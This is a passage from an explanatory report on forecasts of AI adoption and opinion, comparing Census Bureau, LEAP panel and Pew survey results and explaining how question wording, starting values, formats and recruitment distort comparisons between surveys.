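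Expectations from the summer of 2025 are much harder to score because the bureau asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services" when they made their forecasts, but about AI in any business function six months later. Almost any forecast would look far too low against the new figures. Multiplying the old expectations by 1.7, the ratio of 17.3% to 10%, might correct for the change for the average firm. It would still leave large firms' expectations looking much too low, because the rate for the largest firms went from about 12% before the change to about 30% a few months after it, a ratio of 2.5. It is therefore safer to compare only forecasts and results that use the same wording.

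Executives' longer-range expectations are modest. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a net 4% of firms in seven countries expect to start using AI over the next three years. By the Census Bureau's measure, the share of American firms using AI rose 7 percentage points in the eleven months to October 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since most of the executives' firms already use AI and have less room to grow. Oddly, firms in most of these countries expect to use less generative AI in three years. Perhaps the executives think other kinds of AI will replace it, or perhaps they listed their current uses more carefully than their future ones.

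Executives expect AI's effects to grow more than its number of users. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees instead expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so at least one group will be wrong about the direction by 2029. The record so far favours a forecast of very little change. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not affected their headcount in the previous six months, much the same as two years earlier.

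The research company Gartner made a bolder forecast in October 2023. It predicted that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications that rely on them, up from less than 5%. The 80% figure is double the Census Bureau's figure for large firms and above the 69% in the survey of executives. But "have used" could include a single trial two years ago, which neither survey would count, so Gartner's literal prediction may well have been right.

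Spending forecasts are easier to check. A LEAP panelist quoted by Murphy and colleagues looked up Goldman Sachs's 2023 predictions for private investment in AI. The bank predicted $110 billion for 2023, when the actual figure was $93 billion, and $132 billion for 2024, when it was $130 billion. The close 2024 forecast doesn't show that the bank foresaw how many people would take up AI, because investors that year were mostly paying for use they expected later.

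### LEAP's forecasts of work with AI

In 2025, LEAP asked its panel what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 4%, 8% and 18%. Murphy and colleagues describe the superforecasters' forecasts as similar to the experts'. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%. The organisers intend to check the forecasts against the survey by Bick and colleagues.

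TechInformed reports that people used generative AI in 5.2% of work hours in January and February 2026, the measurement closest to the end of 2025. The experts' forecast of 4% was a little low, but the result was well within their range. They had given a 25% chance to a figure below 2.5% and the same chance to one above 6%.

We can extend the trend to estimate the share at the later dates. The share rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, growing by about a third, or 1.5 percentage points, a year.

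| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 8% | 18% |
| Public's median | | 10% |
| If the share keeps growing by a third a year | 10% | 23% |
| If it keeps rising by 1.5 points a year | 9% | 13% |

The experts' forecast for 2030 is between the two trends, while the public's is below both. To end at 10%, the share would have to grow by only about 11% a year from now. That could happen if AI has already reached most of the people whose work suits it. Several panelists expected this limit, arguing that plumbers, bartenders and care workers have little use for a chatbot. Others replied that even a construction worker could use one for safety checks or planning.

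The measure of AI-assisted work hours may also stop rising while AI does more of the work. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that they ask people how long they spent *actively using* AI. One panelist wondered whether a hypothetical legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes thirty minutes with AI would count as half an hour of assisted work or five hours. In this survey it would probably count as half an hour. If people increasingly hand over whole tasks and do something else in the meantime, someone who correctly expected AI to transform office work could still have forecast too high a number.

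### The wrong starting value

LEAP told its respondents that the share of assisted hours had been 2% in September 2024. That figure was out of date. The economists have revised their estimate at least twice, each time upwards:

| Version | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Draft of June 2025 | 1.3% to 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Later revision, 2025 | 1.6% to 6.6% | 4.1% |

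CFO Dive reported the range in the first draft, which the researchers called "highly speculative". The ranges are wide because respondents choose a band of time, such as less than 15 minutes a day, so the researchers can calculate only a minimum and a maximum. LEAP's question gave the June 2025 range of 1.3% to 5.4%, but kept the earlier draft's starting value of 2% and wrongly described it as the range's average. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and use 4.1% as the baseline when they describe the results.

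How much the error distorted the forecasts depends on how people made them. Someone who estimated what share of work hours goes to the kinds of job that suit AI could have ignored the starting value. But anyone who projected growth from 2% would have given about half the number they would have reached from the correct figure. Many probably did something like this, since the question showed past data and let people drag their forecasts along a chart. One optimistic panelist contrasted "current usage (2% of work hours)" with the much larger share of tasks that AI could in principle speed up.

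The error has already distorted the score for 2025. The median expert started from 2% and expected the share to double by the end of the year. Measured consistently, it grew by about 27%, from 4.1% to 5.2%. The experts therefore greatly overestimated growth, but their forecast of the share was still 1.2 points too low. A forecaster who trusted the 2% and predicted the growth correctly would have said 2.5% and missed by 2.7 points, so under LEAP's rules the experts would get a better score for having overestimated growth. A forecast of no change from the correct starting value would have missed by only 1.1 points.

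The error could also decide whether the experts or the public win in 2030. The experts' 18% is nine times the starting value that respondents saw, and the public's 10% is five times. If we take these multiples as their real forecasts and apply them to 4.1%, we get

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Experts: } & 9 \times 4.1\% \approx 37\%\\
\text{Public: } & 5 \times 4.1\% \approx 20\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

On the original forecasts, the experts will be closer if the 2030 figure is above 14%, the midpoint between the public's 10% and the experts' 18%. On the adjusted forecasts, the public will be closer if the figure is below about 29%. A result between 14% and 29% would therefore put the experts closer by LEAP's scoring and the public closer on growth. Growth of a third a year would bring the figure to 23%, near the middle of that range. Whoever scores this question in 2030 should report both comparisons,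 because nobody can now find out what the panel would have forecast if it had seen the right number.

### Daily companionship

LEAP also asked what share of American adults will say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. The starting value was 6%, from a July 2025 AP-NORC poll. The median expert expected 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. The superforecasters again gave similar answers, but the public's median for 2040 was lower, at 20%.

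The experts' forecasts imply that use of AI companions will grow by about 18% a year until 2030 and 7% a year after that, which is slow for a consumer technology. Panelists disagreed mainly about how many people would eventually use them. One compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Another thought the market would be no larger than the share of adults who go to therapy, which that panelist put at a quarter.

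Here the starting value may be too low for a different reason. AP-NORC asked about "companionship" without defining it, while LEAP will accept polls that ask about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. A person who tells a chatbot about a bad day might say no to AP-NORC and yes to a pollster who mentions emotional support. If 10% of people say yes to the longer list in 2027, the experts' forecast will look exactly right, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

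### Adoption errors and capability errors

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI systems. Errors in forecasts of adoption have been less one-sided. LEAP's experts expected AI-assisted work to grow faster in 2025 than it did, and their forecast for robotaxis in 2027 looks far too high. American firms slightly overestimated their own use of AI in 2024. But the experts' forecast that 8% of work hours will be AI-assisted in 2027 is a little below both trends, and commentators who thought in late 2025 that adoption had stalled were soon proved wrong.

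These are only a few cases, and some of the forecasts aren't due yet, but they give a reason not to assume that forecasts of AI use are too low just because forecasts of AI capability were. A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated test scores might sensibly predict higher scores next time, but may well overshoot if they raise their forecasts of robotaxi rides or office use by the same proportion.

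It is harder to tell whether the public tends to overestimate or underestimate adoption. Its forecast of 10% for work hours in 2030 looks low on the present trend, while its forecast of 5% for robotaxis in 2027 looks high, though neither can be scored yet. The public expected less than the experts in both cases. If AI use at work keeps growing by a third a year, the public's work-hours forecast will be further off than the experts', but its robotaxi forecast will probably be closer.

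## Pew's survey of AI experts and the US public

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked AI experts and American adults the same questions about how AI would affect the country over the next 20 years. The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect. But the public was more likely than the experts to expect AI to eliminate jobs, so people who were unenthusiastic about AI may still have expected it to achieve a lot.

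### The two samples

The 5,410 adults came from Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel and answered in August. Of the panel members Pew selected for the survey, 91% took part. The response rate falls to 3% if it includes people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

No list of American AI experts exists, so Pew collected the names of authors and speakers from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research conference, to business events such as the AI Summit New York and meetings on ethics and government. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933. The first invitations got very few replies, so Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card. In the end, 1,013 experts took part, a response rate of 12%.

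Pew says the results represent only the experts who answered. It could not weight the responses because nobody knows the true mix of ages, sexes and employers in the field. Of the respondents, 40% were students, and 68% had worked on or studied AI for less than ten years. About three-quarters were men, and two-thirds worked at universities.

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts for about half an hour each. The survey had too few Black and Hispanic respondents to report their results separately, so the researchers chose seven of each for the interviews. They also chose about as many women as men. Thirty interviews are too few to measure how common a view is, but they give some of the reasoning behind the survey answers. One expert expected truck drivers to be gone in 10 or 20 years, and guessed that AI would create perhaps ten jobs for every thousand it eliminated.

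### The gaps in outlook

In Pew's survey, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. The remaining 38% of each group were equally excited and concerned.

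Pew also asked about ten areas of life. The table ranks seven of them by the gap between the groups.

| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
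| News | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The gaps were roughly 13 to 16 points for the environment, criminal justice and personal relationships. Each question went to about half of each group, so a gap of less than about five points could be due to chance.

Medicine was the only area in which more of the public expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections, where 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected a negative effect, and slightly more pessimistic about news. Loyalty to their own field alone therefore can't explain the experts' optimism about medicine and the economy, since it should have made them more positive about elections too.

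### Which jobs would shrink

Pew's questions about employment were the closest it came to asking for forecasts. The table shows the share of each group who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, ordered by the size of the gap between the groups.

| Jobs | Experts | Public | Experts minus public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% | +29 |
| All jobs in the US | 39% | 64% | −25 |
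| Lawyers | 38% | 23% | +15 |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% | −12 |
| Musicians | 35% | 45% | −10 |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% | −10 |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% | −7 |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% | +2 |
| Mental health therapists | 27% | 29% | −2 |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% | +1 |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% | 0 |

The figure averages 45% for both groups across the ten occupations, but the public was far more likely to expect fewer jobs overall. Experts may have expected new kinds of work to make up for the losses, since 19% thought AI would lead to more jobs overall, compared with 5% of the public. Or people may have answered the general question based on their overall worry about AI, and the specific ones by thinking about what a lawyer or a cashier does. The ten occupations, which Pew chose, are too few to settle this.

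The truck-driver gap is simpler to explain, because experts thought more highly of driverless technology than the public did. Pew's Jeff Gottfried linked the experts' answer to improvements in that technology, according to NBC Miami, a local news outlet. Asked about AI as it was in 2024, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought it would do better than a professional at driving someone from one place to another. LEAP's experts look far too optimistic about robotaxis in 2027, but a forecast for trucks in 2044 leaves much more time for the technology to spread.

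### Expecting AI and approving of it

Respondents asked whether AI's effect will be "positive" have to predict what AI will do and then decide whether they would like it. Someone who thinks AI will soon write most popular songs could call its effect on the arts negative because it will put musicians out of work. Someone who thinks AI will never write a decent song might also choose "negative", because they expect a flood of bad ones. The two answers look the same in the results, although the two people disagree about AI's abilities.

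People who make the same prediction can also differ in how enthusiastic they are about it. One of Pew's interviewees was excited about AI automating code, even though much of their own work was software engineering. A colleague who made the same prediction could easily have been "more concerned than excited".

Some of Pew's other questions measure expectations more directly, and on these the public didn't consistently expect less of AI than experts did. The public was more likely to expect job losses, and 40% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "think on its own" within 20 years, compared with 25% of experts. The public was also more likely to expect AI to cause major harm to humans (35%, compared with 20% of experts). Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, also said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 36% of the public thought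 people were making AI out to be a smaller deal than it should be, and that the same share thought the descriptions were about right.

Productivity is the main exception, with a larger gap between experts and the public than any result in the two tables. Pew found that 74% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to make humans more productive, compared with 17% of the public. Including "somewhat likely" raises the figures to 92% and 42%, so the gap isn't due to the public choosing milder words. Many respondents probably doubted that AI would help much, though a few may have reasoned that it would do the work itself or that people who relied on it would lose their skills.

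The public also had a lower opinion of what AI could already do. For each of the eight tasks Pew listed, a larger share of experts than of the public thought AI would do better than people, including medical diagnosis (41% of experts and 26% of the public) and customer service (42% and 19%). The public was less sure, which explains part of the gap. On driving, 5% of experts and 23% of the public said they didn't know. The gap is still large if we leave those people out, with about 54% of experts and 25% of the public thinking AI would drive better than people.

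However, the experts rated AI lower than the public did on some tasks. For writing songs, 62% of experts thought AI would do worse than a professional, compared with 43% of the public. Experts were also more likely to say this about writing news stories. They seem to have had firmer views than the public, both favorable and unfavorable.

The two groups may not have had the same technology in mind. In Pew's survey, 27% of the public said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, while 79% of experts thought Americans did so that often. Experts were probably counting the software that ranks social media posts or flags suspicious card payments, which most people don't notice. People who think of AI as chatbots have less reason to expect it to transform medicine.

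In Pew's survey, the public was sceptical about AI's benefits and its current skills, but still expected it to replace many workers. It did not expect AI to help the remaining workers very much. Disapproval of AI is therefore poor evidence that people doubt its power to disrupt.

### Differences among the experts

Men in the expert sample were more optimistic about AI than women. Among men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. A larger share of men were also more excited than concerned (53%, compared with 30% of women) and expected a positive effect on schools (68%, compared with 42%). Among the public, the gap on AI's effect on the country was much smaller, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting it to be positive.

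Because the sample was mostly male, its headline figure partly reflects who answered. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would have given

$$\frac{63\% + 36\%}{2} \approx 50\%$$

instead of 56%. That is still about three times the public's figure, and female experts were more positive than men in the general population.

Race may also account for a little of the gap. Half of the experts were Asian, and English-speaking Asian adults were the most positive racial group in Pew's public sample. But only 31% of them were positive, compared with 56% of the experts.

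Experts at universities and private companies differed much more in their trust of the industry than in their expectations for AI. Among company experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. That gap is only slightly larger than chance could explain, because the sample included only about 210 company staff. But 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company staff.

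### Later surveys of the public

Pew repeated two of the questions in June 2026, surveying 3,488 members of the public but no experts. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. They also report that 52% were more concerned than excited, almost the same share as in 2024, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The published question wording is the same as in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the rise on jobs is probably a real change of opinion.

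The change was largest among adults under 30. In 2024 they were less worried than older people, but the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% that year to 55% in 2026. The share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

In February 2026, Pew asked nearly the same question about AI's overall effect. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 16% expected a positive effect over 20 years and 40% a negative one. The 2024 figures were 17% and 35%, but Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* shows that the newer question was about "society" rather than "the U.S.", which may account for some of the difference. Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%.

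Public opinion of AI in medicine may have worsened since 2024, although the newer questions are different. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found the public split over whether AI would make patients' outcomes better or worse. They also found that 60% of people were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. A patient could be uncomfortable with AI and still believe that it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor.

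### Which answers could be checked

Almost none of these answers can be scored yet. The 20-year period ends in 2044, and even then people will disagree about whether AI's effect on schools or the economy was positive. Respondents also gave no probabilities. Each of the 62% of experts who expected fewer truck drivers might have been nearly certain or only slightly inclined to think so, which means the figure can't be treated as a 62% forecast and given a Brier score.

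The job questions look easier to check because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures by occupation. But Pew asked whether AI would "lead to" fewer jobs, and a falling count would not show that AI was the cause. Long before chatbots, shops were replacing cashiers with self-service tills and newspapers were cutting staff as advertising moved online. Total employment is even harder to interpret. It could rise with the population even if AI had eliminated millions of jobs, or fall because of a recession.

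The early evidence doesn't support the public's fears about job losses. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that, according to research, job losses due to AI are much rarer than people think. But this is only the second year of the 20-year forecast period, so people who expect most of the losses in the 2030s could still be right.

The experts' most common answer differed from the public's for only three of the ten occupations, so only those three could show which group was right. Experts most often expected fewer truck drivers, while the public most often expected little difference. For teachers and musicians, the public most often expected fewer jobs and experts most often expected little difference. Among the other seven occupations, most of both groups expected fewer cashiers, for example, and both most often said AI would not make much difference for doctors.

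Truck drivers would make the best test. If their numbers fell while road freight held steady or grew, driverless trucks would be the obvious explanation, and the experts would have been right. Teachers are a worse test because their numbers also depend on birth rates and school budgets. Musicians are hard to count because many are self-employed, and the bureau's main survey of employers leaves out the self-employed.

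## Why forecasts from different surveys are hard to compare

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as Pew had in 2024. LEAP's experts gave answers close to those of Pew's experts, but LEAP's public respondents were far more optimistic than Pew's.

| Expected a positive effect | Pew, 2024 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56% | 57.5% |
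| Superforecasters | Not surveyed | 69.8% |
| Public | 17% | 42.0% |
| Gap between experts and public | 39 points | 15.5 points |

Pew's figures suggest that experts and the public see AI's future very differently, while LEAP's suggest a moderate disagreement.

### Why LEAP's public was more optimistic

Wording probably explains little of the 25-point difference. Both figures combine "very" and "somewhat" positive answers, and both questions cover the same country and period. If LEAP's wording had made positive answers easier to give, its experts should also have been more positive than Pew's, but the two groups were only 1.5 points apart.

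The answer options could matter more. Pew Research Center let people say that the effect would be equally positive and negative, which 33% of the public and 23% of experts chose, or that they were unsure (16% and 6%). The Forecasting Research Institute published only the positive share in its summary of LEAP's results, but Pew's figures show how much a shorter list of options could have changed. Suppose Pew had allowed only "positive" and "negative", and everyone else had split in the same proportions as those who chose a side. The positive shares would have been

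$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Public: } & \frac{17}{17+35} \approx 33\%\\
\text{Experts: } & \frac{56}{56+15} \approx 79\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

That would still leave the public's share 9 points below LEAP's figure, and it would put the experts' share more than 20 points above LEAP's figure for them. Leaving out only the people who were unsure brings the experts' share much closer, to 60%, but raises the public's to just 20%. The answer options therefore probably account for about 3 of the 25 points.

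The date explains almost nothing, because Pew's result for the public had barely changed by February 2026.

That leaves recruitment, which could account for 20 points or more. Pew recruits at random, while Murphy and colleagues relied mainly on volunteers from the institute's earlier studies. The sample's mix of ages, incomes and other weighted traits can't be the main reason, because even men and English-speaking Asian adults, two of the more optimistic groups in Pew's survey, were well below 42%. LEAP's volunteers must differ from other Americans in some way the weights don't capture, such as an interest in technology. Many had also spent months reading about AI and writing down their reasoning, which may have changed their opinions.

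They weren't positive about everything. Two-thirds expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as among the experts.

Pew's 17% is the better estimate of what Americans think. LEAP's public sample may also give unrepresentative forecasts of AI progress, but it is hard to say whether they are higher or lower than those of Americans overall, because people who dislike AI don't necessarily expect less progress.

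Recruitment seems to matter less for experts. Of the experts who answered LEAP's first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave respondents with these ties less weight to correct the imbalance, the overall results barely changed.

A few days can matter more for questions about AI capabilities than they did for Pew's question. LEAP's spring survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR, which measures these time horizons, published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours was more than double the record when the survey opened, but only about 10% above the record in the survey's last three days.

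### A probability for a date, or a date for a probability

Researchers can ask how likely an event is by 2100, or in which year its probability will reach 90%. A person with consistent beliefs should give answers that agree, but groups of respondents often give answers that conflict.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Each person saw one of the two formats. The table gives the median answers.

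| Question | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

When asked how likely the event was by 2100, the researchers said 70% and the public said 60%. When asked for the year by which it would be 90% likely, the researchers said 2100 and the public said 2075. Both groups gave a higher probability in the second format, and the public's answers were further apart. The researchers seem to expect the event sooner than the public does in the first format, but later in the second.

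The main reason is probably that people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, because it never rises above 75%. The median researcher put the chance of "never" at 10%, which is just low enough for the chance to reach 90%.

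Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between question formats in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. But in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, asking for a year instead of a probability halved the expected wait for human-level AI.

The choice of average can matter even more than the format. Researchers and the public both gave a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance of subjective experience in AI, but the mean was 2101 for researchers and 2179 for the public. A few people who named years centuries away raised the means without affecting the medians. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median could therefore make people who gave the same answers appear to disagree by a century.

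### Every task, every job, or "if it happens"

Forecasts can also depend heavily on how a survey describes the event. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but an even chance of taking over every occupation only by 2116.

The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. People asked about occupations may have given later dates because they first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further off. Neither date alone shows what researchers think about human-level AI.

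A date may also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. LEAP's spring survey asked for the probability that most of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked *when* this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, on that condition, an even chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability for 2050:

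$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\% .$$

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.50/0.80 = 62.5\%$. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. That is the date to compare with an unconditional forecast, such as the 2047 forecast from Grace and colleagues.

The forecasts are also for different events. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. The event forecast for 2047 requires machines to do physical tasks too, and more cheaply than people. LEAP's event is easier to achieve in both respects, but its forecast date is later.

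### Predicting what a panel will say

In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prizewinning novel and outperform any freelance programmer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes LEAP's question: what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030? The 23% was therefore a predicted share of a vote, which is different from the scenario's probability, just as a party's expected share of the vote in an election is different from its chance of winning.

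Two people could both answer 23% with very different beliefs about AI. One might think rapid progress has a 23% chance and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it happens. The other might be certain that progress will not be rapid, but expect 23% of the panel to say it was.

The writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that a footnote in the paper described yet another question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". That differs from the probability of rapid progress too, because the panel may be wrong. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really was rapid and with 20% probability if it wasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

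$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 36\% .$$

After titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem, the institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody knows how many respondents understood it that way. The question and its scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

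The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, argued that even a stubborn panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what the others will say. But with only a single number, readers can't separate what someone expects of AI from what they expect of the panel. titotal suggested a better approach, which is to ask people directly for the probability of each scenario and then add a question about the panel that can be scored.

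Karger thought the mistake had no large effect on the paper's results, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of them, since it concerned only one of 18 questions. But that question was important because few of the others were about AI progress as a whole.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since changed the question, but its summary contains a similar mistake. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others for the probability that "rapid" would be an expert panel's most common choice. The institute's summary, which has the same title, again leaves out the panel and reports the economists' average as a 14% chance that progress will most closely match the rapid scenario.

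The fall from 23% to 14% does not necessarily mean that experts became more sceptical, because the change of question could have lowered the figure without any change of opinion. Someone who expects 48% of the panel to choose "moderate" and 22% to choose "rapid" should give "rapid" much less than a 22% chance of being the most common choice. The groups also differed, since the 23% came from all of LEAP's experts and the 14% only from economists.

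Another 23% in the LEAP paper is a share of experts, rather than a probability or a predicted vote. The paper reports that 23% of experts expect AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, meaning that their median forecast was a score of at least 90%.

### Time, money and careless answers

In the first three surveys of LEAP's panel, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes per survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. Each survey had five or six forecasting questions, so the public spent about five minutes on each question and superforecasters about sixteen. These times are minimums because the timer stopped when people left the page to look something up. Pew, by comparison, aims for 10 to 15 minutes for an entire survey.

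LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters $83, yet the superforecasters spent twice as long, so higher pay doesn't explain the extra time. If they turn out to be more accurate than the experts, part of the reason may be that they tried harder. Finding out whether superforecasters have better judgement, and not just more patience, would require comparing experts and superforecasters who spent similar amounts of time.

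Careless answers don't seem to explain why LEAP's public participants usually expect slower progress than the experts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other. Careless answers could still make the public's forecasts less accurate by adding random errors.

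LEAP's prizes for accuracy may also affect its forecasts. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast more accurately when their reward depended on a proper scoring rule. But prizes can't have had this effect on answers to LEAP's question about whether AI will be good for the country, because that question has no correct answer to reward.

People who are unsure also tend to choose round numbers. Every median year in the table on subjective experience is a multiple of 10 or 25. The researchers and the public both gave a median of 2050 for an even chance, but they may agree only because both groups like round numbers. Dreksler and colleagues think the forecasts they collected are more useful as a guide to current attitudes than as predictions.

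Some surveys have respondents choose a range instead of giving an exact probability. In the survey in GovAI's *Appendix B*, Americans chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely various global risks were within ten years. The survey team recorded "less than 5%" as 2.5% and "40–60%" as 50%. Since 2.5% was the lowest value an answer could receive, someone who thought a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance would be recorded as giving it a 2.5% chance. Comparing that answer with a superforecaster's 0.38% would exaggerate the disagreement.

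GovAI's list at least included "I don't know". Without that option, some people answer 50% to mean "no idea", which can raise a group's median considerably. Suppose that in a survey of 100 people, 72 give probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and the other 28 don't know. If the 28 can say so, the median of the remaining answers is 20%. If they all choose 50%, the median rises to 28%. Having 28 unsure people in 100 is realistic, since 28% of Pew's public respondents were unsure how AI would affect criminal justice. Experts are usually less likely to say they don't know, so this habit can make the public seem to give an unlikely event a higher probability than experts do.

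### A checklist for comparing two figures

Comparing groups within a single survey avoids most of these problems, although the Pew and LEAP results show that recruitment can still change the gap a great deal. Before comparing figures from different surveys, it is worth checking the following:

- **People:** Did the organisers recruit and weight respondents in similar ways?
- **Dates:** Did any major AI result come out between the surveys, or while one was still open?
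- **Event:** Do the definitions match on physical work, cost, and whether AI only has to be able to do something or people have to use it?
- **Format:** Did both surveys ask for a probability or both for a date, and could people answer "never"?
- **Conditions:** Does either forecast apply only if something else happens?
- **Target:** Did people predict the event itself, or what a panel would say about it?
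- **Uncertainty:** Could people say "don't know", and what did the researchers do with those answers?
- **Statistic:** Is each figure a median, a mean or a share of respondents?

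## The panel that asks all three groups the same questions

LEAP's 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and roughly 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions in the same few weeks. In the first three surveys, in 2025, the public usually expected less progress than the experts, but the typical difference between one expert and one member of the public was small.

### How the institute built the panel

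The experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers wanted people a government would consult, and 12 of the experts had been on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Industry was the hardest field to recruit from. According to Murphy and colleagues, 57 of the 1,640 industry staff on the institute's lists took part, compared with 96 of 881 policy researchers. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. The organisers weight the experts' answers to correct such imbalances and to make the four fields count equally, though this hardly changes the median on a typical question.

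Members of the public, most of them volunteers from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies, receive $8 per survey. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. That was almost all the superforecasters on the panel, but only about three-quarters of the members of the public.

The organisers set resolution criteria in advance, and settle some questions with outside statistics and others by polling the panel. They dropped one question about the use of AI in school lessons because too many people misunderstood it. They reward both accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations, and keep the criteria for judging explanations secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them.

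### How often the public expected less, and by how much

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions where it is clear which answers imply more AI progress. They counted each date and each quantile separately, which gave 68 forecasts. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 48 of them (71%) and more in 14 (21%). In the other six (9%) there was no statistically significant difference.

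These 68 forecasts are far from independent. Nine of them come from a single question about AI-discovered drugs, including four of the 14 in which the public expected more progress.

The counts show how consistent the gap is but not how large. For that, Murphy and colleagues use a measure called Cliff's delta. Imagine pairing every expert with every member of the public and comparing the two forecasts in each pair. Then

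$$\delta = \frac{\text{pairs where the expert expects more} - \text{pairs where the lay person expects more}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

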